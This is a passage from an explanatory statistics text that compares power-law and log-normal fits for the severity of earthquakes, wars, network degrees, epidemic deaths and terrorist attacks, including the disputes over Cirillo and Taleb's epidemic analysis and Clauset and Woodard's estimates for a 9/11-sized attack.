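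For earthquakes worldwide, a single power law with an index of about 0.67 would have passed the goodness-of-fit test for the whole range. Corral and González also compared it with the log-normal, which led them to separate the largest earthquakes, which follow a steeper law above a magnitude of about 7.6. Earthquakes with ten times the moment are about 5 times rarer on the single fit, but about 12 times rarer among the largest earthquakes. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1. The bootstrap estimate for the largest earthquakes is 1.05 ± 0.16, so the mean is finite on the best estimate. For the fireballs, the estimate is 0.95 ± 0.35, which leaves open whether the mean is finite.

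Rainfall records have the opposite problem from small samples. With millions of events, the goodness-of-fit test detects tiny departures and rejects almost any simple formula. Corral and González note that smaller random subsamples of some rainfall records would pass, both as power laws restricted to a range and as log-normals. More data can therefore turn a pass into a rejection even when the distribution of rainfall stays the same. One record of more than a million rain clusters over the oceans still passed as a power law, but only across a hundredfold range of rain volume.

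Physical limits explain some of the departures from a power law. For example, the size of an ocean basin restricts the strongest cyclones, and the power law for cyclones holds only in the middle of the range. Corral and González warn that the cyclone and fireball databases are small and that longer records could change the results.

### Wars and data breaches

Clauset tested the severities of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The power law passed with a p-value of 0.78, compared with 0.20 for the earlier war record, but the higher value does not mean stronger support. With only 51 events in the tail, a log-normal would probably have passed too, so the result mainly shows that the data are consistent with a power law.

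Clauset also tested whether new wars start at a constant average rate, as in Richardson's model, and the intervals between the wars on the list were consistent with that. The finding gives some support to treating wars as independent events, which the test of severities requires, but it offers little evidence about other kinds of war. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* also covers 264 civil wars from 1946 to 2008. Their severities are highly skewed too, but generally lower, so a tail fitted to wars between states may not apply to them.

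Maillart and Sornette found a power law in data breaches in 2010, but Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest did not in 2016. Even if the later result is right, breaches could still have a heavy tail.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

The strongest objection to all these tests comes from research on networks, which consist of nodes, such as people or web pages, and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of links, and researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Degrees don't measure harm, but network scientists have far more data than researchers who study war and have argued in more detail about what a power-law claim should mean.

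In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) collected 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Many had links that were directed or changed over time, so they converted each data set into one or more simple networks and applied the tests to each network. They then counted how many data sets met increasingly strict requirements.

| Requirement | Share of data sets |
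|---|---|
| Power law passes for at least half the simple networks | 29% |
| The tail also has at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| The tail index also lies between 1 and 2, and no rival fits significantly better | 10% |
| Nearly all the simple networks meet these conditions | 4% |

Another category required only that no rival distribution fit better than the power law, whether or not the power law itself fitted. It contained 46 per cent of the data sets, while 49 per cent met neither this condition nor the weakest one in the table. The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48 per cent of data sets and significantly worse in 12 per cent, with the other 40 per cent undecided. Even the thin-tailed exponential fitted significantly better than the power law in 41 per cent and significantly worse in 33 per cent.

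The widely quoted figure of 4 per cent depends partly on the required index, since a network with a perfect power law and an index of 2.5 would not qualify. But the 29 per cent in the first row does not depend on the index, and the choice of threshold, as noted earlier, somewhat favours the power law.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argue that no one should expect real data to follow an exact power law, because several processes shape a real network and all of them are subject to noise. They compare the search for pure power laws with expecting objects on Earth to move without friction. In preferential attachment, the best-known model of how scale-free networks grow, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Even in this model, the distribution of links per node only approaches a power law in the tail.

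Their alternative is regular variation, the definition of a fat tail given earlier:

P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−α),

where ℓ(x) is the slowly varying factor. Voitalov and colleagues estimate the shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α, with the Hill estimator and two others. All three converge to the right value for any regularly varying distribution if the sample is large enough. They call a list of degrees a power law if every estimator gives ξ above 1/4, which means a tail index below 4. They say openly that this limit is arbitrary.

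By this standard, 49 per cent of 35 networks with undirected links had power-law degrees. Among 49 networks with directed links, the share was 24 per cent if both incoming and outgoing links had to qualify and 82 per cent if either was enough. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Broido and Clauset, but their figures make power laws look much less rare.

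No finite sample can test the broader definition. Voitalov and colleagues give two examples. In one, all but 1 in 5,000 values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the rest follow a power law. The distribution is fat-tailed, but a sample of 1,000 will probably contain nothing from the tail. In the other, a power law with an index of 1 has an exponential cut-off at 500. The far end of its tail is thin, but samples of well under 500 values look like a power law because they contain almost no values near the cut-off. They also describe a model of network growth whose degrees are not regularly varying but show no noticeable departure from a power law until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

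The log-normal gives reason to doubt Voitalov and colleagues' view that a wrong classification should be unlikely if the sample is large and all the estimates exceed 1/4. Its true ξ is zero, but the estimates can approach zero extremely slowly as the sample grows. For the 10,000 log-normal events with σ = 3 described earlier, the largest 100 would typically give a ξ of about 1.0 with the Hill estimator and 0.9 with the moments estimator (one of the other two), both far above 1/4. The 49 per cent may therefore include networks with log-normal degrees, which the strict tests at least try to identify.

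*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tested whether networks depart from a power law only because they are finite. If so, the departure should change predictably with the network's size. The study created smaller versions of each network by sampling nodes at random, and found that many networks followed the predicted pattern. It also notes that correlations between the degrees of neighbouring nodes can cause the standard tests to reject a true power law. The method might be hard to apply to wars or blackouts, because sampling events at random reduces the number of events but not the size of the system in which they occur.

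In the commentary *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) traces the dispute to two ideas of what a scale-free network is. Some researchers mean an ideal object that a growing network approaches as its size tends to infinity, while others mean a property of the finite network in the data. A network could fail a statistical test today and pass it after growing further by the same process, or the reverse. Holme suggests keeping both ideas and giving them different names.

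### What each definition implies for extremes

For a forecaster, the two definitions provide different information. A strict power law with a known threshold and index gives the probability of an event of any size, provided the formula continues to hold beyond the record. Regular variation gives no such probability. It implies that

P(X ≥ 10x) / P(X ≥ x) = 10^(−α) · ℓ(10x)/ℓ(x),

and that the last factor approaches 1 eventually, but not how soon. Suppose one harm follows a pure power law with an index of 1.4 and another has the same threshold and index but ℓ(x) = 1 + ln(x/u). Events at least 1,000 times the threshold are then nearly eight times as common for the second harm. Both tails are fat and share an index, so a finding of regular variation would not reveal the difference.

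Real harms also have a ceiling. Deaths in a war, for example, are limited by the size of the population, and a distribution with an upper limit is never regularly varying, so war deaths cannot meet the definition literally. Network scientists can let the limit rise as the network grows, but a forecaster of wars has to work with roughly the present population. The forecast depends on whether a power law is a good approximation between the largest recorded event and the ceiling. Neither the strict tests nor regular variation covers that range, because the tests examine smaller events and regular variation describes what happens as sizes grow without bound.

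Holme quotes Stumpf and Porter's principle that knowing whether a distribution is heavy-tailed is far more important than knowing whether a power law fits it. He says most of his colleagues had come to follow this principle. It is good advice for someone deciding whether to trust an average or whether a few events are likely to dominate the total. Clauset and colleagues likewise say that network engineers planning capacity may need to know only that the tail is heavy. But knowing that is not enough to estimate a return period. In the earlier example with 100 tail events, the fitted power law and the true log-normal were both heavy-tailed, but the frequencies they gave at 1,000 times the threshold differed by a factor of almost 60.

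### A mechanism as well as a fit

Stumpf and Porter argue that a power-law claim needs statistical support from sufficient data and a mechanism that explains why the distribution should have that form. They consider most published claims deficient in both. In physics, systems that share an exponent can share underlying dynamics, as happens at phase transitions. According to Physics World, Stumpf and Porter find that inferring shared dynamics from a shared exponent has an unpromising record in other fields.

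A claim about mechanism needs evidence beyond the fitted distribution. Voitalov and colleagues stress that completely different processes can produce networks with identical degrees, so researchers cannot identify the process from the degrees alone. Likewise, a fit to the severities of attacks or blackouts is not enough to identify the process that produced them.

Some general arguments for power laws are also circular. Stumpf and Porter mention that adding up many heavy-tailed quantities leads to a power-law tail. Corral and González point out that the limit theorems behind this claim yield a power law only if the individual quantities already have power-law tails. Sums of independent log-normal losses, for example, tend towards a bell curve, because each loss has a finite variance.

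Wildfires show that a plausible mechanism cannot replace a test. In models of self-organised criticality, a system accumulates stress or fuel until it remains close to instability, and a small trigger can then start an avalanche of any size. These models predict power laws, and fires and earthquakes both spread similarly. The evidence for a power law is good for southern Californian earthquakes, but a log-normal described more of the record for the wildfires that Corral and González examined. They know of no version of these models that produces log-normals. A simpler process produces them when an event grows in steps and each step multiplies its size by a random factor. The logarithm of the size is then a sum of random terms and tends towards a bell curve. Evidence about how fires, attacks or breaches actually grow could therefore help to choose between the two distributions when data on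 severity alone cannot.

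## The dispute over deaths in epidemics

Epidemics grow by multiplication, since each infected person can infect several others, and such growth can produce either a log-normal or a power-law distribution. Cirillo and Taleb claimed in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (April 2020) that deaths per epidemic are fat-tailed with an index below 1, which would make the theoretical mean number of deaths infinite. Corral objected in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (July 2020) and later published a fuller analysis of the same data.

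### Seventy-two epidemics

The data set lists 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 estimated deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Most of the figures come from a Wikipedia list. Cirillo and Taleb give a low, an average and a high estimate for each epidemic and work mainly with the averages. The mean is 4.9 million deaths and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, with 137.5 million, accounts for 39 per cent of all the deaths.

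Two diagnostics support Cirillo and Taleb's claim. One is the mean-excess plot, which they had also used for wars. It shows how far the epidemics above a given threshold exceed it on average. The average excess rises from about 18 million deaths at a threshold of 1 million to 43 million at a threshold of 10 million, which suggests a power law. They left out the three rightmost points, where the average depends on very few epidemics.

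The maximum-to-sum ratio divides the largest death toll so far by the total so far. If the mean is finite, the ratio tends to zero as the record grows, because no single event can keep a fixed share of the total. Squaring each death toll first gives the same check for the variance. When the epidemics are added in chronological order, the ratio for deaths jumps to 0.65 at the Black Death and falls to 0.39 by the end of the record. The ratio for squares ends at 0.68. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that even the mean is probably infinite.

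Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which makes the tail index 0.62. The 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from 0.60 to 2.64, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.38 and 1.66. The mean is finite when the index is above 1, so the estimate does not rule out a finite mean. They concede this in a footnote, but reply that the variance would still be infinite and that they prefer an infinite mean because of the maximum-to-sum ratio and a Hill plot.

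Two further checks are less reassuring than they look. In 10,000 copies of the data, with each death toll changed at random by up to 20 per cent, ξ was always above 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.10. Removing up to seven epidemics at random also left it above 1. But the first check measures only the effect of errors in the death tolls. The standard error, which reflects how much the estimate would vary between different sets of 25 epidemics, is five times as large as that standard deviation. A range of 20 per cent is also narrow for figures like these, since estimates of deaths in the influenza of 1918–1920 run from 17 million to 100 million.

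Cirillo and Taleb argue for precaution. If one epidemic can kill more people than all the others together, an average of past deaths or the expected outcome of an epidemiological model is a poor basis for deciding how much to prepare. Their example is Dutch dykes, whose builders plan for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. They also object to comparing epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, because yearly deaths from such accidents are thin-tailed.

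### A log-normal for the same deaths

Corral fitted two distributions to the same average estimates, and both passed the goodness-of-fit test.

| | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | about 33,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Epidemics above it | 43 | 72 |
| Parameters | tail index 0.34 | μ = 10.43, σ = 3.60 |
| Goodness-of-fit p | about 0.20 | 0.94 |

The log-normal describes the whole list, but this is a limited advantage, because Cirillo and Taleb make no claim about small epidemics and the 29 that killed fewer than 33,000 people provide little evidence about the largest ones. The higher p-value also does not make the log-normal more probable.

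The estimated index depends on where the tail begins, which is a stronger reason for doubt. The table gives Hill estimates calculated from the listed averages, and its last column gives the values that Corral's fitted log-normal would typically produce.

| Threshold | Epidemics at or above it | Hill estimate | Expected under the log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 43 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.43 |
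| 1 million | 18 | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 0.52 |

A pure power law starting at 33,000 deaths would give roughly the same index at every threshold, whereas the local slope of a log-normal steepens with size. The estimated index rises, as it would under either a log-normal or a power law that begins at about a million deaths. Only 18 epidemics remain at that threshold, too few for the estimates to distinguish between these explanations.

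Corral also applied Cirillo and Taleb's two diagnostics to simulated log-normal records. The results looked like those from the real epidemics, although a log-normal has a finite mean and variance. The average excess also rises without limit under a log-normal, in a curve that bends only gradually. The maximum-to-sum ratio tends to zero, but extremely slowly, because half of the fitted log-normal's mean comes from the roughly one in 5,000 epidemics with more than about 14 billion deaths. The largest event will usually dominate the total until a record contains thousands of epidemics. The diagnostics are therefore good evidence that the tail is not thin, but poor evidence that it follows a power law rather than a log-normal.

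An epidemic can't kill fourteen billion people, so the log-normal also needs an upper limit. Its mean is about 26 million deaths without a limit and about 14 million if no epidemic can kill more than 8 billion people. Even the lower figure is almost three times the recorded average.

Another of Corral's tests uses the logarithms of the severities. Under a power law, ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore 1 whatever the tail index. Under a log-normal, the logarithms above the threshold follow the upper part of a bell curve, and the coefficient is below 1.

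For the 43 epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, the logarithms of the tolls divided by 33,000 have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 0.75, close to the 0.76 that Corral's log-normal predicts. Under the power law, the ratio in samples of 43 would vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 0.75 is low but not low enough to reject the power law. For the 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths, the ratio calculated from that threshold is about 1.0. The power law predicts 1 and the log-normal 0.84, but the typical error with 18 epidemics is over 0.2, which is larger than the difference between the predictions. Four of the 18 have a listed toll of exactly one million, probably because of rounding.

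### Missing epidemics

The record has large gaps. The list contains only one epidemic that began between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485, the Black Death. Eleven entries cover the nineteen centuries before 1485, and 61 cover the period since. The early entries are also larger, with a median of 200,000 deaths compared with 50,000 for the later ones. Chroniclers and historians most likely recorded the great plagues but left out many smaller ones. That would make the recorded tail heavier than the true one, though large epidemics in regions with poor records could be missing too.

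The entries also follow no consistent rule about what counts as one epidemic. Plagues in Naples, the Netherlands, London, France, Malta and Vienna between 1656 and 1679 have separate entries, but the third plague pandemic has one entry for 1855 to 1960. The incomplete death tolls of unfinished epidemics matter less than one might expect. COVID-19 is entered at 133,500 deaths, the average estimate in April 2020. Replacing this with 3.5 million, roughly the toll after 72 weeks, lowers the Hill estimate for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths only from 0.343 to 0.335.

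Corral claims only that the data do not establish the power law. He does not claim to have refuted it, and it passed his test. The log-normal he proposes is still heavy-tailed.

### The chance of a billion deaths

The practical difference between the fits appears beyond the largest recorded epidemic. Suppose an epidemic has killed more than 33,000 people. Under Corral's power law, the chance that it kills more than a billion is

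(10⁹/33,000)^(−0.343) = 30,303^(−0.343) = 0.029, or 2.9 per cent.

For the log-normal, the calculation uses the logarithms of both severities. The logarithm of a billion is 20.72, which lies (20.72 − 10.43)/3.60 = 2.86 standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve has a share of 0.0021 beyond that point. The logarithm of 33,000 is 10.40, almost exactly at the mean, with a share of 0.503 beyond it. The chance is therefore

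0.0021/0.503 = 0.0042, or 0.4 per cent.

The power law makes such a disaster about seven times as likely. That power law has an index of 0.34, but Cirillo and Taleb's index is 0.62, so the factor of seven does not measure the gap between their position and Corral's. The table also includes Cirillo and Taleb's own fit, multiplied by 25/43 because 25 of the 43 epidemics reached their threshold.

| Deaths of at least | Power law, index 0.34 | Cirillo and Taleb's fit | Log-normal | Recorded share of the 43 |
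|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 14% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| 100 million | 6.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 billion | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0 |

Cirillo and Taleb's fit is much closer to the log-normal than to the other power law, even at a billion deaths. Most of the sevenfold gap comes from extending an index estimated from modest-sized epidemics to larger ones, and relatively little comes from the choice between a fat tail and a merely heavy one. The sampling error is also large, as the interval for Corral's index, 0.24 to 0.45, gives chances from about 8 per cent down to 1 per cent.

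No listed epidemic killed a billion people, but this is weak evidence against any of the fits because only 15 of the 43 began when more than a billion people were alive. Cirillo and Taleb also rescaled past epidemics to the present world population, which makes the Black Death equivalent to 2.7 billion deaths and the plague of Justinian to 2.2 billion. This is perhaps the best argument for taking the extreme tail seriously, since it relies on two recorded events rather than a fitted curve. However, it assumes that the same share of people would die today, and changes in medicine, travel and population density could raise or lower that share.

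### Where the world population enters

To cap deaths at 7.7 billion, the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb used the transformation they had earlier applied to wars. It hardly changes the recorded tolls, but it turns 3.85 billion deaths into 5.3 billion and the death of 99 per cent of humanity into about 35 billion. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they obtained a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

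That shadow mean of 20.1 million seems too low for their own fit. Their formula gives this figure with a scale parameter they fitted to all 72 epidemics, but it gives about 57 million with the scale parameter fitted to the 25 large ones.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, argues that the transformation has no physical justification. He compared it with other ways of ending a power law, using an index of 0.62, a threshold of 200,000 deaths and a world population of 8 billion. The recorded average in his table is 14.0 million deaths.

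| How the tail ends | Average deaths above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Another transformation with the same limit | 3.9 million |
| Sharp cut at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Exponential cut-off on a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Exponential cut-off on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which they regard as a smooth way to respect the limit, surprisingly gives a higher average than a sharp cut. Corral traced this to the probability density. Under the untransformed power law, about one in 700 of these epidemics would kill more than 8 billion people. A sharp cut removes that probability, whereas the transformation moves it to values near the limit, where the density becomes infinite. As a result, the transformed distribution makes an epidemic that kills between 90 and 100 per cent of humanity about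 three times as likely as one that kills between 50 and 60 per cent. Nothing in the record supports this pattern, and a real disease would probably spread less easily to the last survivors than to the first victims.

Corral also thinks the world population is a poor upper limit, because an epidemic usually reaches only part of a population. Statistical physicists would estimate how the cut-off grows with the size of the area an epidemic can spread through. They would need to know where each death occurred, and no historical list includes that.

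He concludes that calculating the mean from these data is pointless, because the result mostly reflects the chosen model. His models begin to differ at about a billion deaths, and he puts the chance that a record of 72 epidemics contains one that large at about 1 per cent. That estimate is too low for the real list, because he applies the index of 0.62 from 1,000 deaths upwards, which implies far fewer large epidemics than the list contains. Cirillo and Taleb's fit to the 25 largest gives a chance of about 24 per cent. His conclusion still holds, because one or two such epidemics would hardly be enough to choose between the models.

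### Growth rates and later evidence

Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have published a direct reply to Corral. Thirteen days after his first comment, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, repeated that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed. They describe the log-normal as milder than the Pareto distribution, another name for a power law, and treat the earlier paper as having shown that the Pareto applies. They do, however, offer a possible mechanism. If deaths grow as X = e^(rt), where r is the average growth rate and t the duration, and r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, then

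P(X ≥ x) = P(r ≥ ln x / t) = x^(−λ/t).

If deaths grow as e^(rt) and the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, deaths at time t follow a power law with index λ/t, even though the growth rates are thin-tailed. Small errors about the growth rate therefore become very large errors about deaths, which is a good reason to distrust single-number forecasts. But if r follows a normal distribution, the same equation gives a log-normal distribution of deaths. Exponential growth thus supports a heavy tail, but choosing between the power law and the log-normal would require data on how growth rates vary among epidemics. Taleb and colleagues use simulated rates drawn from an exponential distribution, so the power law in their example follows from that assumption.

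Corral discusses a different theoretical argument for the power law. In a simple branching process, each case infects a random number of others. If the average is exactly one, the total number of cases follows a power law with an index of ½, which is close to the estimates from the record. If the average is below one, the power law has an exponential cut-off, which moves to larger epidemics as the average approaches one. The argument therefore holds only if the average stays near one. Public measures and growing immunity might push it towards one, but a new disease in an unprotected population can start well above that.

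Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) later collected a larger data set for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. It covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease and left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They analysed intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world population, instead of total deaths. They argue that intensity has no upper bound, because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short, and so they needed no transformation at the extreme end.

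A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with ξ = 1.40 and therefore an index (1/ξ) of 0.71. About 150 epidemics lay above the threshold, which gives an approximate interval of 0.56 to 0.98 for the index. This interval is narrower than the one from Cirillo and Taleb's 25 epidemics, and its upper end is just below 1. The fit changed little when Marani and colleagues randomly altered the recorded intensities by up to 50 per cent.

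These results give Cirillo and Taleb some independent support, since the new record is more systematic and avoids the long medieval gap. But the two indices are not directly comparable, because an epidemic that kills slowly can cause many deaths and still have a low intensity. Marani and colleagues' main article reports no comparison with a log-normal, so Corral's question about the 72 epidemics remains unanswered for the longer list.

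## Extrapolating to events larger than any on record

A fitted tail gives the share of tail events that exceed any chosen size, including sizes that no event has yet reached. To turn that share into a forecast, the analyst also needs λ, the number of tail events per year. Events of size x or more then have an expected annual frequency of

λ · (x/u)^(−α).

The return period T is 1 divided by this frequency. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years is

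1 − e^(−t/T).

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) includes a simple version of this calculation for the attacks of 11 September 2001. There were 994 terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people between 1968 and 2007, about 25 a year. The attack on New York killed 2,749, or 275 times the threshold of ten. With a tail index of 1.4, about one in 2,600 attacks above the threshold should be at least that deadly. The return period is therefore 2,600/25, or about 105 years, and the chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years is 32 per cent.

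The estimated chance depends on where the power law starts. If the analyst applies the same index to all 13,274 deadly attacks, with a threshold of one death, the chance falls to 18 per cent. That version is less believable because it implies that 4.0 per cent of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when the actual share is 7.5 per cent.

An event with a return period of 105 years may happen twice in 105 years or not at all. People easily misread the return period as the time until the event is due. For any long return period T, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) gives the chance of no such event in T years as about 37 per cent, of exactly one as about 37 per cent, and of two or more as about 26 per cent.

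### Three sources of uncertainty

The parameters are uncertain because the record is finite. If the estimated index is wrong by δ, the return period is wrong by a factor of (x/u)^δ. An error of 0.1, roughly the standard error of the index in this example, changes the return period by a factor of 1.26 at ten times the threshold, 1.75 at 275 times and 4 at a million times. For a 9/11-sized attack, the return period is 60 years if the index is 1.3 and 183 years if it is 1.5.

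The form of the model is uncertain because several curves fit the recorded events about equally well but diverge beyond the largest one. Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012) write in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* that extrapolation requires "an act of faith" that the mathematical regularity assumed for the unseen tail already holds among the observed events. With more events, researchers can test that regularity within the range of the record but not beyond it.

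The future may also differ from the record. If attacks become twice as frequent and their severities keep the same distribution, every return period halves. If the index changes, the effect on return periods grows with the size of the event. The usual confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the parameters, and assumes that the analyst has chosen the right curve and that conditions will stay the same.

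### The chance of a 9/11-sized attack

Clauset and Woodard tested whether 9/11 was an outlier in size among terrorist attacks. They removed it from the record before fitting, so that it could not raise its own estimated probability. The largest remaining event, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people. For each model, they drew 10,000 bootstrap records from the remaining attacks, fitted the model to each one, and calculated the chance that at least one tail event in 40 years kills 2,749 people or more.

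The average of these chances is the estimate, and their spread gives a 90 per cent interval. Clauset and Woodard used three models because the power law, the log-normal and the stretched exponential had all been plausible for these data in earlier tests. The return periods in the last column follow from the average probability per attack that Clauset and Woodard report for each model.

| Model | Threshold | Chance in 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Return period |
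|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% | 87 years |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 112 years |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% | 192 years |
| Log-normal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% | 334 years |

The power law has a wider interval when the threshold can vary. This is because 15 per cent of the artificial records gave a threshold of four or five deaths and an average index of about 1.2, which makes very deadly attacks more common.

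Clauset and Woodard summarise their result as 11 to 35 per cent, which is the range of their four estimates, not a confidence interval. The estimates' confidence intervals together run from 6 to 67 per cent. Some of their other checks gave estimates above 35 per cent. Using another record, the Global Terrorism Database, they estimated 53 per cent, with an interval of 12 to 85 per cent. When they fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the estimate was 56 per cent.

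Some estimates for subsets of the record are inconsistent with the estimate for the whole, because an attack of a particular kind cannot be more likely than an attack of any kind. The estimated chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack was 35 per cent for all attacks, but 48 per cent for international attacks and 37 per cent for attacks with explosives. Clauset and Woodard point out that the intervals for international and for all attacks overlap, and advise caution with subsets. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3 per cent with the threshold set by the procedure and 23 per cent with it fixed at ten deaths.

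### Combining models that disagree

An analyst who needs a single number can give each model a weight and average the annual frequencies. With equal weights, the three models with a threshold of ten deaths give a return period of about 175 years. But the analyst has to choose the weights by judgement, because the record is not enough to distinguish between the models. Clauset and Woodard decided against averaging, arguing that it can hide the uncertainty about the tail's form and produce intervals that are too narrow.

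The choice of weights matters more for larger events. Suppose that at some size a power law gives a return period of 1,000 years and a log-normal gives 60,000. Averaging the two frequencies with equal weights gives a return period of about 1,970 years, nearly twice the power law's. The log-normal adds little to the average, so the combined frequency is roughly the power law's frequency multiplied by the weight the analyst chose for it.

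All three models support the less precise conclusion that 9/11 was not statistically unlikely. Clauset and Woodard set the threshold for "unlikely" at an estimated probability below 1 per cent. Even the log-normal gives 11 per cent, and its frequency would have to be about 12 times lower to reach 1 per cent. The models' frequencies differ by a factor of only three or four, so the disagreement does not affect this conclusion. It would matter to an insurer setting a premium for such attacks, because a return period of 87 years implies almost four times the expected cost of one of 334 years.

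The models agree this well partly because the extrapolation is short. 9/11 was 275 times the threshold but only about five and a half times as deadly as the next deadliest attack in the record. The conclusion also depends on which models the analyst includes, since one credible model that gave a probability below 1 per cent would put it in doubt.

### Disputes about the tail

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six comments with the article, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one of them, Reich and Porter (2013) proposed a generalized Pareto distribution and fitted it to the same attacks without 9/11.

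| Attacks with more than | Number | Shape parameter ξ | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% (3.1–18.3%) |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% (0–7.1%) |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | 0% (0–0.2%) |

At the highest threshold, the fitted tail is thin and 9/11 is clearly an outlier. Reich and Porter argue that the lower thresholds include too many ordinary attacks. They compare these attacks to thunderstorms, which are a doubtful guide to tropical storms, and question whether 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. A graph of the average excess over each threshold also suggested to them that a threshold of ten deaths was too low. But they do not call the original analysis inappropriate, and they note that the power law's results depend much less on the threshold.

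The estimate from 33 attacks also has a weakness, because it leaves out 9/11. Removing the largest event makes any fitted tail lighter, especially in a small sample. Under Reich and Porter's fit, the 33 attacks exceeded the threshold by an average of about 95 deaths. Adding 9/11 back would raise this average to about 170. One event has far less influence on the index fitted to the 994 attacks with ten or more deaths.

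Calling 9/11 an outlier would not make the risk of another attack like it negligible. If 9/11 came from a different process, the other attacks cannot be used to estimate how often that process produces such events. The only evidence is then one event in 40 years, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 1,600 years for the return period, assuming a constant rate.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives. The power law visibly misfit the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks, which have little effect on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov rule for choosing the threshold. Mohler fitted a second, steeper power law above 80 deaths, which lowered the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing from 37 to about 4 per cent. The evidence for the change of slope is modest (p = 0.07), and he chose 80 deaths by eye. He concedes that the sample may be too small.

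He also suggests checking whether a model's largest events are physically plausible. With an index of 1.4 and 994 tail events, there is a 5 per cent chance that the largest attack kills about 12,000 people or more and a 1 per cent chance that it kills 37,000 or more. Experts could judge whether attackers with knives or guns could kill that many. If not, a single power law for all weapons is wrong for the largest attacks. Schoenberg (2013) proposed a power law with an exponential cut-off, which fits some earthquake and wildfire records better. Under that model, 9/11 might be an outlier.

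Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap intervals on artificial data. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true probability about 90 per cent of the time in four of six experiments, but only 64 and 71 per cent of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution, which only approaches a power law, and the procedure estimated the threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail. Clauset and Woodard's simulations had given accurate estimates, but they used data from an exact power law.

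In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that flexible models are more likely to overfit as the threshold rises and the sample shrinks. This is a fair criticism of a two-parameter fit to 33 attacks. A simpler model reduces random error, but it does not reduce the bias that arises if the tail bends away from a power law.

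Clauset and Woodard also give the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the severity of terrorist attacks. In one mechanism, from earlier work by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, attackers who plan for longer can kill exponentially more people but are more likely to be caught before they attack. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that researchers still dispute which mechanism, if any, is correct, so this is only a modest reason to prefer the power law.

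The claim that the probability is "not negligible" is therefore well supported if a model fitted to attacks with ten or more deaths also describes much deadlier ones. Reich and Porter's fit at that threshold gives a probability of about 9 per cent, close to the log-normal model's 11 per cent. The claim fails if only attacks with more than 100 deaths are relevant, and 33 events are too few to show whether they are.

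### Changing conditions

Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of a 9/11-sized attack in 2012–2021, this time with 9/11 in the record. Recorded deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They used three scenarios for the number of future attacks rather than trying to predict it.

| Model | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
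|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

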